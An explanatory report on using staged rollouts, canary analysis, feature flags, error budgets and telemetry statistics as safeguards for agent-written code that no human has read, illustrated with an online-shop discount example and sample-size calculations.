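# Staged rollout and production telemetry as safeguards for code no human has read

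## What are these safeguards, and why are they being asked to replace reading the code?

Staged rollout means releasing a software change to successively larger shares of users or machines, with a check between stages. The checks use telemetry, which is the metrics, logs and traces that a running system produces. If the telemetry looks wrong, the team can do a rollback, which returns the system to its previous version or configuration. Large internet companies have worked this way for years, usually after running automated tests and having colleagues read the code.

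Coding agents have made the second of those layers harder to maintain. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, tests and changes code over many steps with little human direction. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, and some developers have stopped trying. These developers ship unread code, meaning code that reaches users without anyone having read it closely enough to explain what it does. Other safeguards now have to catch the problems a reader would have caught.

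### The path of a change

Take an online shop that is running a 20% sale and also accepts €10 vouchers. Until now customers could use only one or the other, but the owners want to let people combine them. The sale should come off first and the voucher second, so a €100 basket should cost €70. A coding agent writes the new discount calculation.

The change then has to pass the pre-merge checks, which are the tests, analysis and reviews required before it is merged, or added to the shared code. An automated test might feed in a €100 basket and compare the answer with an expected price. Traditionally, a colleague also reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections.

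After the merge, the team deploys the code by installing the new version on the shop's servers. The team releases it by letting customers get the new behaviour. Both often happen at the same moment, but a team can separate them with a feature flag, a switch that the program reads while it runs and that turns a piece of code on or off for chosen users without a new deployment. The shop could deploy the new calculation on Monday with the flag off, so that everybody still pays the old prices, and release it on Tuesday by turning the flag on for 1% of customers. If the release goes badly, the team can turn the flag off again without reinstalling anything.

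A team that deploys server by server over several days gains little if somebody then turns on the feature flag for every customer at once. Even with the flag off, a bad enough fault in the new code can stop the whole program from starting.

The small first group that receives a change is called the canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running large services, compares the method to an A/B test because some traffic goes to the new version, the rest stays on the old one, and the team looks for differences. This report calls a comparable group still running the old version the baseline; Google calls it the "control". The bake time is how long the team observes a stage before the change goes further. The shop might compare failed checkouts in the two groups over a bake time of two hours. If the groups look alike,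 the new calculation goes to 10% of customers, then to half, then to everyone.

These safeguards limit the blast radius, which is the share of users or machines that a faulty change can harm before someone stops it. Google gives the example of a version that fails one request in five. Releasing it to everyone at once makes 20% of all requests fail, while releasing it to a canary that takes 5% of the traffic makes 1% fail (20% of 5%). Rollback also shortens the harm, because a team that cannot go back to a version known to work has to find the fault, write a fix and deploy it while the outage continues. The stages are optional, and in July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without them that crashed Windows computers around the world.

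At the end of the rollout, the team keeps the change or reverses it. A change they keep may still be incorrect. Suppose the new code fails only when two sales overlap, and the shop runs overlapping sales only in late November. A rollout in June would finish without trouble and leave a latent defect, a fault in deployed code that does no harm until particular conditions trigger it.

### What a reader added before the merge

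Now suppose the agent got the order wrong and took the voucher off first. The €100 basket becomes €90, the sale reduces that to €72, and the customer pays €2 too much, but nothing crashes. If the same agent also wrote the test, the test may well expect €72. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, an essay on the Mozilla.ai company blog, argues that when one system generates both the code and its tests, the tests may only confirm the assumptions already in the code. A colleague who knew the shop's rule and read the few lines involved would have had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

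Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, cites research that places code review among the more effective ways to find bugs, but stresses that even critical and systematic inspection misses some. It would therefore be unfair to compare production safeguards with a perfect reader. Seemann borrows the standard from the debate on self-driving cars, where the new system has to beat the human one but does not have to be flawless.

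Readers also helped by noticing what was missing. According to Seemann, the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write the tests before the code, is failing to think of a test. Part of the program's behaviour is then left unspecified, but the existing tests still pass. Someone reading the discount code might ask what happens when a €10 voucher is applied to an €8 basket.

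After a real review, at least one person besides the author could also explain how the shop computed its prices, which helps a good deal when a customer complains six months later. The approval recorded the reviewer's name, too. Seemann expects courts to keep looking for the person who signed off on a release, even if a language model wrote the bug.

Programmers have always shipped code they never read. Any modern program relies on libraries and frameworks written by outsiders, and few teams have looked inside them. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* grants this but still sees agent-written code as different in kind. A library comes with an understandable contract, so its users know what it does, what it leaves to them and roughly where it will fail. Code fresh from an agent is new logic written for one purpose, and nobody knows which assumptions went into it or which unusual cases it leaves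 out. This overstates the contrast a little, since many libraries are poorly documented. But a popular library also has thousands of other users who run into its faults, while the shop's discount calculation is used only by the shop's own customers.

### Why the reading is shrinking

The most widely reported figure comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the average daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before selling shares to the public, dated 26 October. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quoted the details from the amended version a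 week later.

Code volume is a poor measure of useful work. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter, it conceded that the number almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. But volume is close to the right measure of the reading load, because padded code takes time to read too. An engineer who spent ten minutes a day reading new code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace.

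Anthropic's own economists also identify human attention as the bottleneck. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. That output includes far more than code, so the estimate does not measure code review specifically. Employees respond by building tools that make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the agents' pipelines.

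Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, interprets those findings using cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that took shape in the early 1980s as computers began to control dangerous machinery. Its central idea is that automation changes the work people do rather than simply reducing it. Hochstein also notes that, although the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, the study includes no discussion of whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Much of the case against reading the code rests on the assumption that it does matter.

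Anthropic sells coding agents and uses them more heavily than almost anyone, so its figures may not describe an ordinary software company. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed a broader sample of 300 million work events, such as code changes, task tickets and calendar entries, from 718 firms. They used the different dates at which firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review: reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

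So people at a typical firm in that sample were doing more review, and it was delaying everything else. That delay creates the temptation to skip review. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* holds that an engineer who carefully reviews AI-written code still owns it in every sense that matters. It argues that the problem is economic, because the speed that makes agents valuable also pushes teams to treat review as a formality.

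On 23 July 2026 Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write code for human readers, announced that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", since he saw no other way to benefit from their speed. Seemann reproduces the statement in full. Martin instead constrains the agents with unit tests, which check small pieces of a program; "gherkin" tests, which describe the desired behaviour in structured everyday language; measures of code quality; and mutation testing, in which a tool alters the code to see whether the tests detect the change. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports that Martin added in August that the last thing a squad of agents needed was for him to look over every line.

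Martin's July statement is best read as a description of how one experienced programmer was working at the time. Seemann noted that by October Martin had pulled back from using the "harness", the apparatus around the agents, though this does not mean he had gone back to reading the code.

### Reviewed, waved through, or never meant for a reader

Discussions of AI-written code often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

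- **A person reviewed the AI-written code.** The agent wrote the discount calculation, and a colleague read it closely enough to explain it. This is not unread code, whoever typed it. Anthropic's 90% is a figure about authorship, and it gives no indication of how much of that code people read.
- **A person approved the code without really reading it.** The colleague glanced at the change, saw that the tests had passed and clicked the button. The code is unread, but the records show a review.
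- **Nobody was expected to read the code.** The team decided in advance to rely on other checks, as Martin did. The code is unread and everyone involved knows it.

Hasty approval is the hardest of these to detect, because in the record it looks the same as a careful review. Goldsmith gives an example from the data company Snowflake. On 18 June 2026, a change co-authored by Copilot Autofix, GitHub's AI tool for repairing code, entered one of Snowflake's public repositories with a security hole in it. Five days later, an AI agent from the security firm Wiz found the hole and used it to get read access to internal engineering and security projects. Snowflake closed the hole the same day. Wiz could not establish whether the AI tool had introduced the flaw or had failed to catch it. Goldsmith blames a human reviewer for trusting a change labelled as a fix. That is plausible, but Goldsmith infers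 it from the outcome, and attentive reviewers also miss security holes.

Goldsmith recommends relying on checks that can block a change by themselves and give the same answer every time, such as a test or a mutation score. An opinion from a tired colleague or another AI model counts only as advice. By that standard, a team that openly doesn't read its code but has strict automatic checks may be safer than one whose reviewers approve everything, because the first team at least knows which protection it has given up.

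Under the definition used here, code that only a machine has examined is still unread, even if that machine is an AI reviewer. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer examines every proposed change before it can merge, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents, so the reviewer is worthwhile but would have missed the rest.

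### What a production safeguard needs in order to work

Every check that Martin named in July happens before the code reaches users. Google says such checks will miss some defects, because test environments never match production exactly and tests do not cover every possible scenario. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* concludes that if people can no longer reason about every line, safety has to move into the running system through telemetry, feature flags, staged rollouts and rollback. It also warns that with "ship fast and observe", users would suffer the consequences of the developers' speed.

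Google's chapter describes canaries as part of a process that also enforces peer review. Using them in place of the reviewer asks more of them. For a production safeguard to stop an error that no reader caught, four conditions have to hold:

1. Something triggers the error while someone, or some automatic check, is watching.
2. The error shows in the telemetry.
3. The team can trace the error to the change that caused it.
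4. The team can reverse the change and its effects.

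## How does a staged rollout decide whether a change may go further?

A staged rollout repeats the same short loop at every stage:

1. Give the change to a canary group.
2. Set up a matching baseline.
3. Collect the same measurements from both groups during the bake time.
4. Compare them.
5. Expand to the next stage, hold, or roll back.

At large companies, software runs most of this loop. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that Google used to evaluate hundreds of thousands of production changes every day. A rollout tool installs the change on part of a service and requests a verdict from the analysis service. The analysis service returns a pass or fail, and the rollout tool then continues, rolls the change back or alerts a person. Google's engineers left out a confidence score because every rollout tool would have needed its own rule for acting on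 it.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta sends every code and configuration change through a similar gate. When a check fails, most production pipelines roll back to the previous version, while some pause and alert the engineer on duty.

### Choosing the canary and the baseline

The canary must be large enough and run long enough to resemble the full release. A handful of requests is a poor test of a service that handles many kinds. Google also warns against running a canary during quiet hours, since performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. But frequent releases limit how long each canary can run. A team that releases daily cannot watch each version for a week, and one that releases 20 times a day has far less time.

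Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, part of the documentation for an open-source deployment system built by Netflix and Google, advises against using the servers already running the old version as the baseline. A server that has been running for two weeks has filled its cache, the store of recently used data that lets it answer quickly, while a newly started canary has an empty cache and can look slow even if its code is identical. The remedy is to start fresh servers with the old version at the same time as the canary, in the same number and with the same kind and amount of traffic. The version is then the main remaining difference between the groups.

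A before-and-after comparison lacks this protection, because the team replaces the old version everywhere and compares today's measurements with yesterday's. If the online shop installs its new discount calculation on Thursday evening, an hour before a big advertising campaign starts, and failed payments then rise, the cause could be the new code or the extra customers. A quiet evening could also hide a real fault. Google gives the example of a Monday release, where the team compares a working day with a weekend. Blue/green deployment, in which a team keeps two complete copies of a system and switches all traffic from one to the other, has the same weakness, although switching back is easy.

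Even a well-matched baseline usually shares databases and networks with the canary, so if the new discount code overloads the shop's database, checkouts slow down in both groups and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore also recommends absolute limits, such as a maximum error rate. Meta uses both comparisons and absolute limits. KL and colleagues found comparisons better for slow or traffic-dependent problems, because daily and weekly patterns affect both groups equally.

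The telemetry must also separate data from the two versions. Even the badly broken canary in Google's earlier example adds only one percentage point to the error rate of the whole service, an increase that can go unnoticed among ordinary errors. The time window must also match the canary period. If a team judges a 30-minute canary by errors in the past hour, it will blame the new version for errors that happened before the canary started.

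### What the team measures

Google advises teams to rank their metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and to use perhaps a dozen at most. For a web service, the best ones are usually failed requests and response time. Google recommends processor and memory use less strongly, because a program can use more of either without any user noticing. Operators learn to ignore or switch off a canary that raises false alarms.

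Meta gives every service default checks on processor use, memory use, crashes and errors. These are a fallback for teams that write no checks of their own, but service owners are expected to add measures of what their own service does.

Business measures can catch faults that cause no technical errors. If a change accidentally hides the order button on some phones, every page still loads correctly but orders fall. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019), a paper from Uber, gives the share of sessions with an order as an example measure, alongside successful logins and app crashes.

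Davidovič and Beyer report that feeding every available metric into the comparison usually gives poor results, since much of Google's telemetry is useful only for debugging narrow problems. A good health metric stays stable while the service is healthy and moves sharply when it is not, and they found such metrics "surprisingly rare".

### Kayenta, an automated judge

Google and Netflix released Kayenta, an open-source program that compares canaries with baselines, in April 2018 (SiliconANGLE, 2018). *Introducing Kayenta*, the announcement by Kaul and Phillips, describes it as an evolution of Netflix's internal canary system. Engineers had often made this comparison by looking at graphs, which was slow and made it hard to tell real problems from noise.

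Kayenta, which works with Spinnaker, fetches the measurements and passes them to a component called a judge. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the default judge evaluates each metric separately, then combines the results.

Suppose the shop records its average checkout time once a minute for an hour, giving 60 values from the canary and 60 from the baseline. The judge applies the Mann–Whitney U test, which in effect pairs every canary value with every baseline value, making 3,600 pairs, and counts how often the canary's is higher. If the versions perform equally well, the canary's value should be higher in about half the pairs. Because the test depends on how the values rank, they don't need to follow a bell curve, and one extreme value has little influence.

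The judge also estimates the typical difference between the groups and puts a 98% confidence interval around it, meaning a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. It labels a metric "High" or "Low" only if the result clears three hurdles:

- **The interval lies outside a tolerance band around zero.** The band extends a quarter of the estimated difference in each direction. If the canary seems 40 milliseconds slower, the band runs from −10 to +10. An interval from 15 to 65 clears it, but one from 5 to 75 does not.
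- **The difference is large enough to matter.** The team can, for example, tolerate an average up to 1.2 times the baseline's.
- **The difference goes in a direction the team cares about.** For checkout time, that would normally mean only increases.

Every other metric with enough data gets a "Pass". In one of Spinnaker's worked examples, response time rises by 23%, more than the allowed 20%, but the metric passes because the data are too noisy to establish a difference. A pass therefore means the judge could not show the canary was worse, which is weaker than showing it was as good.

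The judge then calculates a score for each group of metrics:

*group score = 100 × metrics that passed ÷ metrics judged*

The overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. Say the shop gives errors a weight of 50%, response times 30% and resource use 20%. If all the error and resource metrics pass but one of the two response-time metrics fails, the overall score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 85.

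Two thresholds determine whether a score of 85 is good enough, and Spinnaker suggests starting them at 75 and 95. It also suggests running the canary for three hours and judging it every hour, with at least 50 data points per metric for each judgment. A score below 75 ends the canary at once, and the final score must reach 95. A score of 85 therefore lets the canary continue after the first hour but fails it after the third. A team can also have a person review middling scores. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019) describes a pipeline being tested at Waze, the navigation app, in which an operator had to confirm the result before the rollout continued.

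Averaging can hide a fault. If a group has 20 metrics and only one detects the fault, the group still scores 95 and passes. Teams can mark an important metric as critical, so that a large enough deterioration in it sets the whole score to zero. Google's own service is stricter, because any failed check fails the evaluation.

A staged rollout also needs a rule for missing data, because an error counter may be empty either because there were no errors or because the new version stopped reporting them. By default, Kayenta excludes metrics without data from the group score, but it fails the canary if half or more of all metrics are empty. The team can also require data for a particular metric.

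A team can test a judge before trusting it. Davidovich and Chamley recommend giving it a known bad version, which it should reject, and two copies of the same version, which it should always accept.

Evidence that automated canaries prevent outages comes mostly from the companies that use them. Waze estimated that canary releases could prevent a quarter of its incidents. Davidovič and Beyer think Google's service probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report noticeably more incident reviews among groups that did not use it. Those groups may have differed in other ways, and Davidovič and Beyer admit the effect was very hard to measure.

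### Who sets the limits, and what an error budget adds

KL and colleagues found that most service owners at Meta never changed the default health check. The central team that wrote the defaults was therefore setting the limits for much of the company, although in principle the people who know a service decide what counts as unhealthy. Improving the defaults did more good overall than helping individual owners write better checks.

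The limits need to be strict enough to catch faults without stopping good releases. Engineers who see many false alarms also stop investigating them. Over one year Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting owners replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data before using it. At Google, some users disregarded a failed canary and released a broken version anyway. Google's service learns which differences are normal for each system, which reduces false alarms, but if someone keeps retrying a harmful release, the service eventually learns to accept it.

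The limits discussed so far apply to one change at a time. An error budget adds a limit on the total harm from all changes and other failures. Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines this budget using a service-level indicator and a service-level objective (SLO). The indicator measures how well the service is working for its users, usually as the number of good events divided by all events. The SLO is the target for that number, and the error budget is the difference between the target and 100%.

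*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) ties releases to an error budget, the number of requests a service may fail while still meeting its target. With a target of 99.9% and a million requests in four weeks, the budget is 1,000 failures. Releases go ahead as usual while the service meets its target. If failures over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, only security fixes and repairs of the most urgent problems may be released until the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget also requires a written review.

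A canary limits the errors from a bad version by sending it only a small share of requests. A service with a million requests in four weeks handles about 1,490 an hour. If a team gives everyone a version that fails one request in five, users see almost 300 errors an hour and the error budget runs out in about three hours and twenty minutes. With a 5% canary, users see about 15 errors an hour and the budget lasts nearly three days.

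Google wants three parties to agree on the target. Product managers confirm it is good enough for users, developers agree to reduce risk when the error budget runs out, and the operations team confirms it can meet the target without exhausting itself. If any of them will not enforce the rule, Google advises revising the target or the indicator until they all will.

Freezing releases is also risky because developers often keep writing code during a freeze, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when releases resume after such a build-up. The budget also covers only the failures that the indicator counts. In Google's worked example, every response counts as a success unless it has a server error code, so a response that overcharged a customer without returning such a code would count as a success.

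### Feature flags as a second control

When a canary is a set of servers, the same customer can get inconsistent results. One request may reach a server running the new discount calculation and the next a server running the old one, so the price changes between the basket and the payment page. A feature flag avoids this by turning on the new code per customer instead of per server.

Teams usually choose which customers get a change by running each customer's identification number through a fixed formula that turns it into a number from 0 to 99. At 1%, the change is on for customers who get 0. At 10%, it is on for those who get 0 to 9, so the first customers keep the new behaviour as others are added. The team can also target a particular population. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the feature goes only to people in the United States who use version 2.0 of the Android app.

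Uber's example rollout goes through stages of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users, one stage a day. At the first stage, another 1% of users form the baseline, and the remaining 98% are left out of the analysis. Uber monitors the two groups with a sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the data without increasing the risk of false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a similar approach at Netflix. If a measure deteriorates, the developer or the system can use the flag as a kill switch, turning it off for everyone.

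A flag becomes riskier the longer it stays in the program after the rollout. Once the new calculation reaches every customer, the flag is no longer needed, but removing it takes another code change, and nothing breaks if nobody makes that change. The old calculation then stays in the program too. If somebody turns the flag off a year later, the shop will run code that nobody has tested since the rollout, perhaps on a type of voucher that did not exist when the code was written.

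Flags also multiply the possible versions of the program. With *n* on–off flags there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten flags and more than a million for twenty. Most combinations are harmless, because a flag that changes the colour of a button does not affect discounts. But somebody has to know which flags affect each other, and if no human has read the code, there may be nobody who does. Even testing the flags only in pairs would mean covering 190 pairs for twenty flags.

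Google strongly advises running one canary deployment at a time so that the effects of different deployments do not mix. But Uber rolls out several features in parallel, each as its own experiment.

### Trying the code on copies of real requests

A team can also test new code on real requests before any customer depends on it. With shadow traffic, which Google calls "teeing", the system sends a copy of each request to the new version. The old version still answers the customer, and the team can compare the two answers before the system discards the new version's.

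For the shop, this comparison would show whether baskets with only a sale or only a voucher still cost the same. It would help much less with baskets that have both, because the old code never allowed that combination and so has no correct price to compare against. Somebody still has to know that the €100 basket should cost €70.

Copied requests can also have real effects, so the shadow version must not charge a customer's card a second time or mark a voucher as used. If the team disables those steps, it no longer tests them. Shared caches can also make response times look better than they are, because one version may already have loaded the data that the other needs.

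*FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a change before release can still affect users. Meta records between one in 14,800 and one in 100,000 requests to parts of its recommendation system, then replays them to the old and new versions of a service. No user waits for the results, but the versions under test may call other services that users depend on. In one case, a change sent malformed data to a shared prediction service, and the affected machines could not serve anyone until they were restarted.

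Meta's engineers now send replayed requests to isolated copies of those services where they can. Elsewhere they confine the requests to a small group of machines or stop the experiment when a shared service deteriorates. Over 90 days, programs in the isolated copies of one service crashed or otherwise stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the programs that serve users. Many were repeats of the same crash, so there were far fewer separate faults. The monitors that stop experiments typically act one or two minutes after they first detect a problem, which is too late if a single bad request can disable a machine.

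### The discount at 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%

Suppose the shop handles 100,000 checkouts a day, of which about 1% normally fail, and wants at least 98% to succeed. It uses a feature flag, keeps a baseline group as large as the canary and watches each stage for a day. The agent's code has two mistakes. It subtracts the voucher before applying the sale discount, and when someone uses a €10 voucher on an €8 basket, it produces a negative price, which the payment company rejects.

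| Stage | Failed checkouts, new code | Failed checkouts, old code | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | Expand |
| 10% | 150 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 | Roll back and fix |
| 1%, second attempt | 9 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | Expand |
| 10%, second attempt | 103 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 | Expand |
| 50% | 2,000 of 50,000 | 2,000 of 50,000 | Hold |
| 50%, next day | 510 of 50,000 | 500 of 50,000 | Expand |
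| 100% | 1,010 of 100,000 | No baseline left | Keep the change |

At 1%, the four extra failures could easily be due to chance. At 10%, there are 50, which would rarely happen by chance, so the team turns the flag off. It finds the negative prices, has the agent fix them and starts again at 1%, because the corrected code is a new version. Releasing the first version to everyone would have caused about 500 extra failures in a day.

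At 50%, checkouts fail equally often in both groups, so the change passes the comparison. But the failure rate is 4%, twice what the shop allows. The team holds the rollout and learns that the payment company is having an outage, so rolling back would not have helped. Once the outage is over, the team watches for another day before expanding the rollout.

At 100%, every customer has the new code, so the team can compare results only with earlier days or with its fixed target. Both comparisons look fine, but at every stage the team counted a customer who paid €72 instead of €70 as a successful checkout. The team couldn't detect the error from the average payment either, because it expected the average to change once customers could combine discounts, and the baseline had no combined discounts to compare.

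## How small or rare an error can a rollout detect?

A canary can catch an error only if the error happens during the bake time and the extra failures stand out from the ones that happen anyway. A team can estimate the chance of each before the rollout starts. Most examples below use a web service that handles 10 million requests a day.

### Errors that almost never happen

Suppose each request to the new code fails with probability *p*. A single request succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so if requests are independent, *n* of them all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

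*chance of seeing a failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to fall to 5%. When *p* is small, that takes about 3/*p* requests. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.)

Detecting an error that affects one request in a million therefore takes about 3 million requests. A 1% canary on this service gets 100,000 requests a day, so the team would have to wait 30 days. If the canary ran for the three hours that Spinnaker suggests, the team would have about a 1% chance of seeing the error at all.

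Later stages are much more likely to expose it. This is how the same error would fare in Uber's example schedule, with one day per stage:

| Stage | Requests to the new code | Chance of a failure in this stage | Chance of a failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 500,000 | 39% | 45% |
| 20% | 2 million | 86% | 93% |
| 50% | 5 million | 99% | over 99.9% |

More often than not, the first two stages would finish without a failure. They would also do almost no harm, since a 1% canary would produce one such failure every ten days. In *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022) model this tradeoff, in which a small stage limits the damage from a defect but delays its discovery. They assume that the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of users, so a canary of 1,000 users exposes defects 20 times as fast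 as 50 internal testers, and the full 10,000 users expose them 200 times as fast. They call this assumption a simplification, because testers try to break the program.

Conversely, if *n* requests produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After a day at 1% with no failures, it can rule out only rates above about one in 33,000. An error just below that limit would cause up to 300 failures a day once everyone had the new version.

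All of this assumes that the requests are independent trials. If an error depends on the customer, for example on an unusual character in a surname, 100 requests from one customer amount to roughly one trial, so the team should count customers instead. If *p* is zero until the November sales begin, a rollout in June will not expose the error, however many requests it serves.

### Errors that blend in with ordinary failures

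Most services always have some failures, from causes such as dropped connections and expired cards. The team therefore learns nothing from one more failure and has to show that the canary fails more often than the baseline.

Let *p₁* be the failure rate of the old version and *p₂* that of the new one. A standard formula gives the number of requests needed in each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

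The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of an alarm when the difference is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by luck. If a service normally fails 0.10% of requests, the formula gives these results:

| Failure rate of the new version | Requests needed per group | Time with a 1% canary | Extra failures by then |
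|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10% | 930 | 13 minutes | 9 |
| 0.20% | 23,500 | 5.6 hours | 24 |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 16 days | 165 |
| 0.1001% | 15.7 billion | 430 years | 15,700 |

(The first row is only approximate, because the formula is less accurate when a group has very few failures.)

Smaller regressions harm more requests before the team catches them. Halving the difference in failure rate between the versions roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Each request is half as likely to suffer an extra failure, so the total number of extra failures roughly doubles.

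Few teams would wait 16 days. If a team watches the 0.11% version for one day at 1%, it has only about a 10% chance of detecting the problem. It will probably expand the rollout, and then the new version will cause 1,000 extra failures a day for as long as it stays in use.

An increase of 0.01 percentage points may not matter much on its own, but ten such increases double a failure rate of 0.10% to 0.20%. Each of the ten releases could pass, because the baseline for each canary already includes the earlier increases. Lindon and colleagues describe this build-up as a strong concern at Netflix. A fixed limit on the failure rate, or an error budget, can catch it.

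The team could expect to see the one-in-a-million error in the last row of the table within 30 days if it stood out, but if it looks like any other failed request, the wait is 430 years. Teams can therefore gain a lot by recording errors by type. If the new code produces an error message that the old code never did, the background rate for that message is zero, and a single occurrence is evidence, though somebody still has to notice it and take it seriously.

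The formula also explains why the online shop didn't detect the negative prices until the second stage of its rollout. The prices raised failed checkouts from about 1% to 1.5%, and detecting that increase takes about 7,750 checkouts per group. The first stage had 1,000 and the second had 10,000.

A team could save time by comparing the canary with all the remaining traffic instead of an equally small baseline. For the 0.11% version, the canary would then need about 870,000 requests instead of 1.65 million. But Zhao and colleagues keep the groups equal to avoid Simpson's paradox. If the canary grows from 1% on a quiet Monday to 50% on a busy Friday, while the baseline shrinks from 99% to 50%, nearly all the canary's data come from Friday. If every version fails more often on Fridays, the new one will look worse in the combined data even if it is just as good.

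### Many metrics, many false alarms

The 5% limit on false alarms applies to each metric separately. If a team checks 20 independent metrics on a good release, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance is usually lower in practice because real metrics often move together. For example, a slow service also tends to have more failed requests.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the metrics, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. The overall rate then stays just below 5%, but each metric needs nearly twice as much data. Detecting the 0.11% version would take about 3.1 million requests per group, during which it would cause about 310 extra failures. Adding a metric that rarely detects a fault therefore delays the detection of faults in all the others.

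Frequent releases multiply false alarms in the same way. A team that releases 20 times a day and tests a single metric at the 5% significance level can expect about one false alarm a day, even if every release is fine.

### Looking early and often

The sample-size formula assumes that the team waits for all the data and then tests once, but a bad version may be harming users during the wait. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix developers ran the tests in Kayenta, the company's canary analysis tool, several times during a canary, hoping to catch faults early.

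Each extra look at the data raises the probability of a false alarm. A 5% false-alarm rate becomes about 8% with two evenly spaced looks and about 14% with five. The increase is smaller than for separate metrics, because each look includes the data from the previous ones, but the rate keeps rising for as long as the team keeps looking.

Lindon and colleagues simulated the extreme case. They generated 100 pairs of data streams with no real difference between them and tested after every new pair of values, up to 5,000 pairs. The Mann–Whitney test, which Kayenta uses, raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 simulations, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov, another common test, in 64. Their own sequential test raised none.

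A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each look, so that the whole series stays within the 5% limit however long it continues. One simple way to do this is to divide the 5% among the looks. The second look gets a quarter of the first look's share, the third gets a ninth of it, and so on. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum (π²/6), the team can choose a first share that makes the total exactly 5%. Netflix uses a more efficient formula based on a similar principle.

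A method that lets a team check results repeatedly has a wider margin of error than one that allows only one look, but the team can stop as soon as a serious fault becomes clear. Suppose a team wants to know what share of videos start within two seconds. With 10,000 observations, the single-look method gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way, and Netflix's sequential formula, which allows repeated looks, gives about 2.8. The sequential formula would need roughly four times as much data to match the single-look precision.

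Netflix's engineers watch the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. A new version could make a few viewers wait far longer without changing the average, so the sequential test compares the whole distribution of delays in the two groups. Developers can set it to raise an alarm only when delays increase.

Lindon and colleagues report two faults that the method caught in real canaries:

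- **Slower starts.** The test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the data still allowed an increase in the typical (median) delay of anywhere from 11 to 255 milliseconds, so the developers knew that the new version was slower before they knew by how much.
- **Failed playback.** A bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The test detected it after 11 seconds, because successful starts were arriving less often from the canary than from the baseline.

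They estimate that the earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more in both cases. Netflix chose to publish these two successes, and both used measures with a lot of data. Detection takes longer for a rarely used device, and viewing habits may change during the longer test, which weakens one of the method's assumptions.

A test also needs a way to end when the release is healthy, since one that can only raise alarms would run forever. Netflix lets developers choose a difference too small to matter and ends the canary once the data rule out anything larger. By Netflix's formula, it could take up to 1.3 million observations per group to show with 95% confidence that the two groups differ by no more than one percentage point anywhere in the range.

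Sequential tests can still give too many false alarms if they treat related observations as independent. At Uber, one person may open the app many times in a week, and those visits resemble each other. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by splitting the users at random into, say, ten sets and recalculating the result with each set left out in turn. If the result changes a lot, it is less certain than it would be if the visits were independent. They tried this on a week of Uber data, testing every hour for a difference between two randomly chosen groups that had no real difference. The uncorrected test raised too many false alarms, but the correction kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

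### Letting the risk set the size of the next stage

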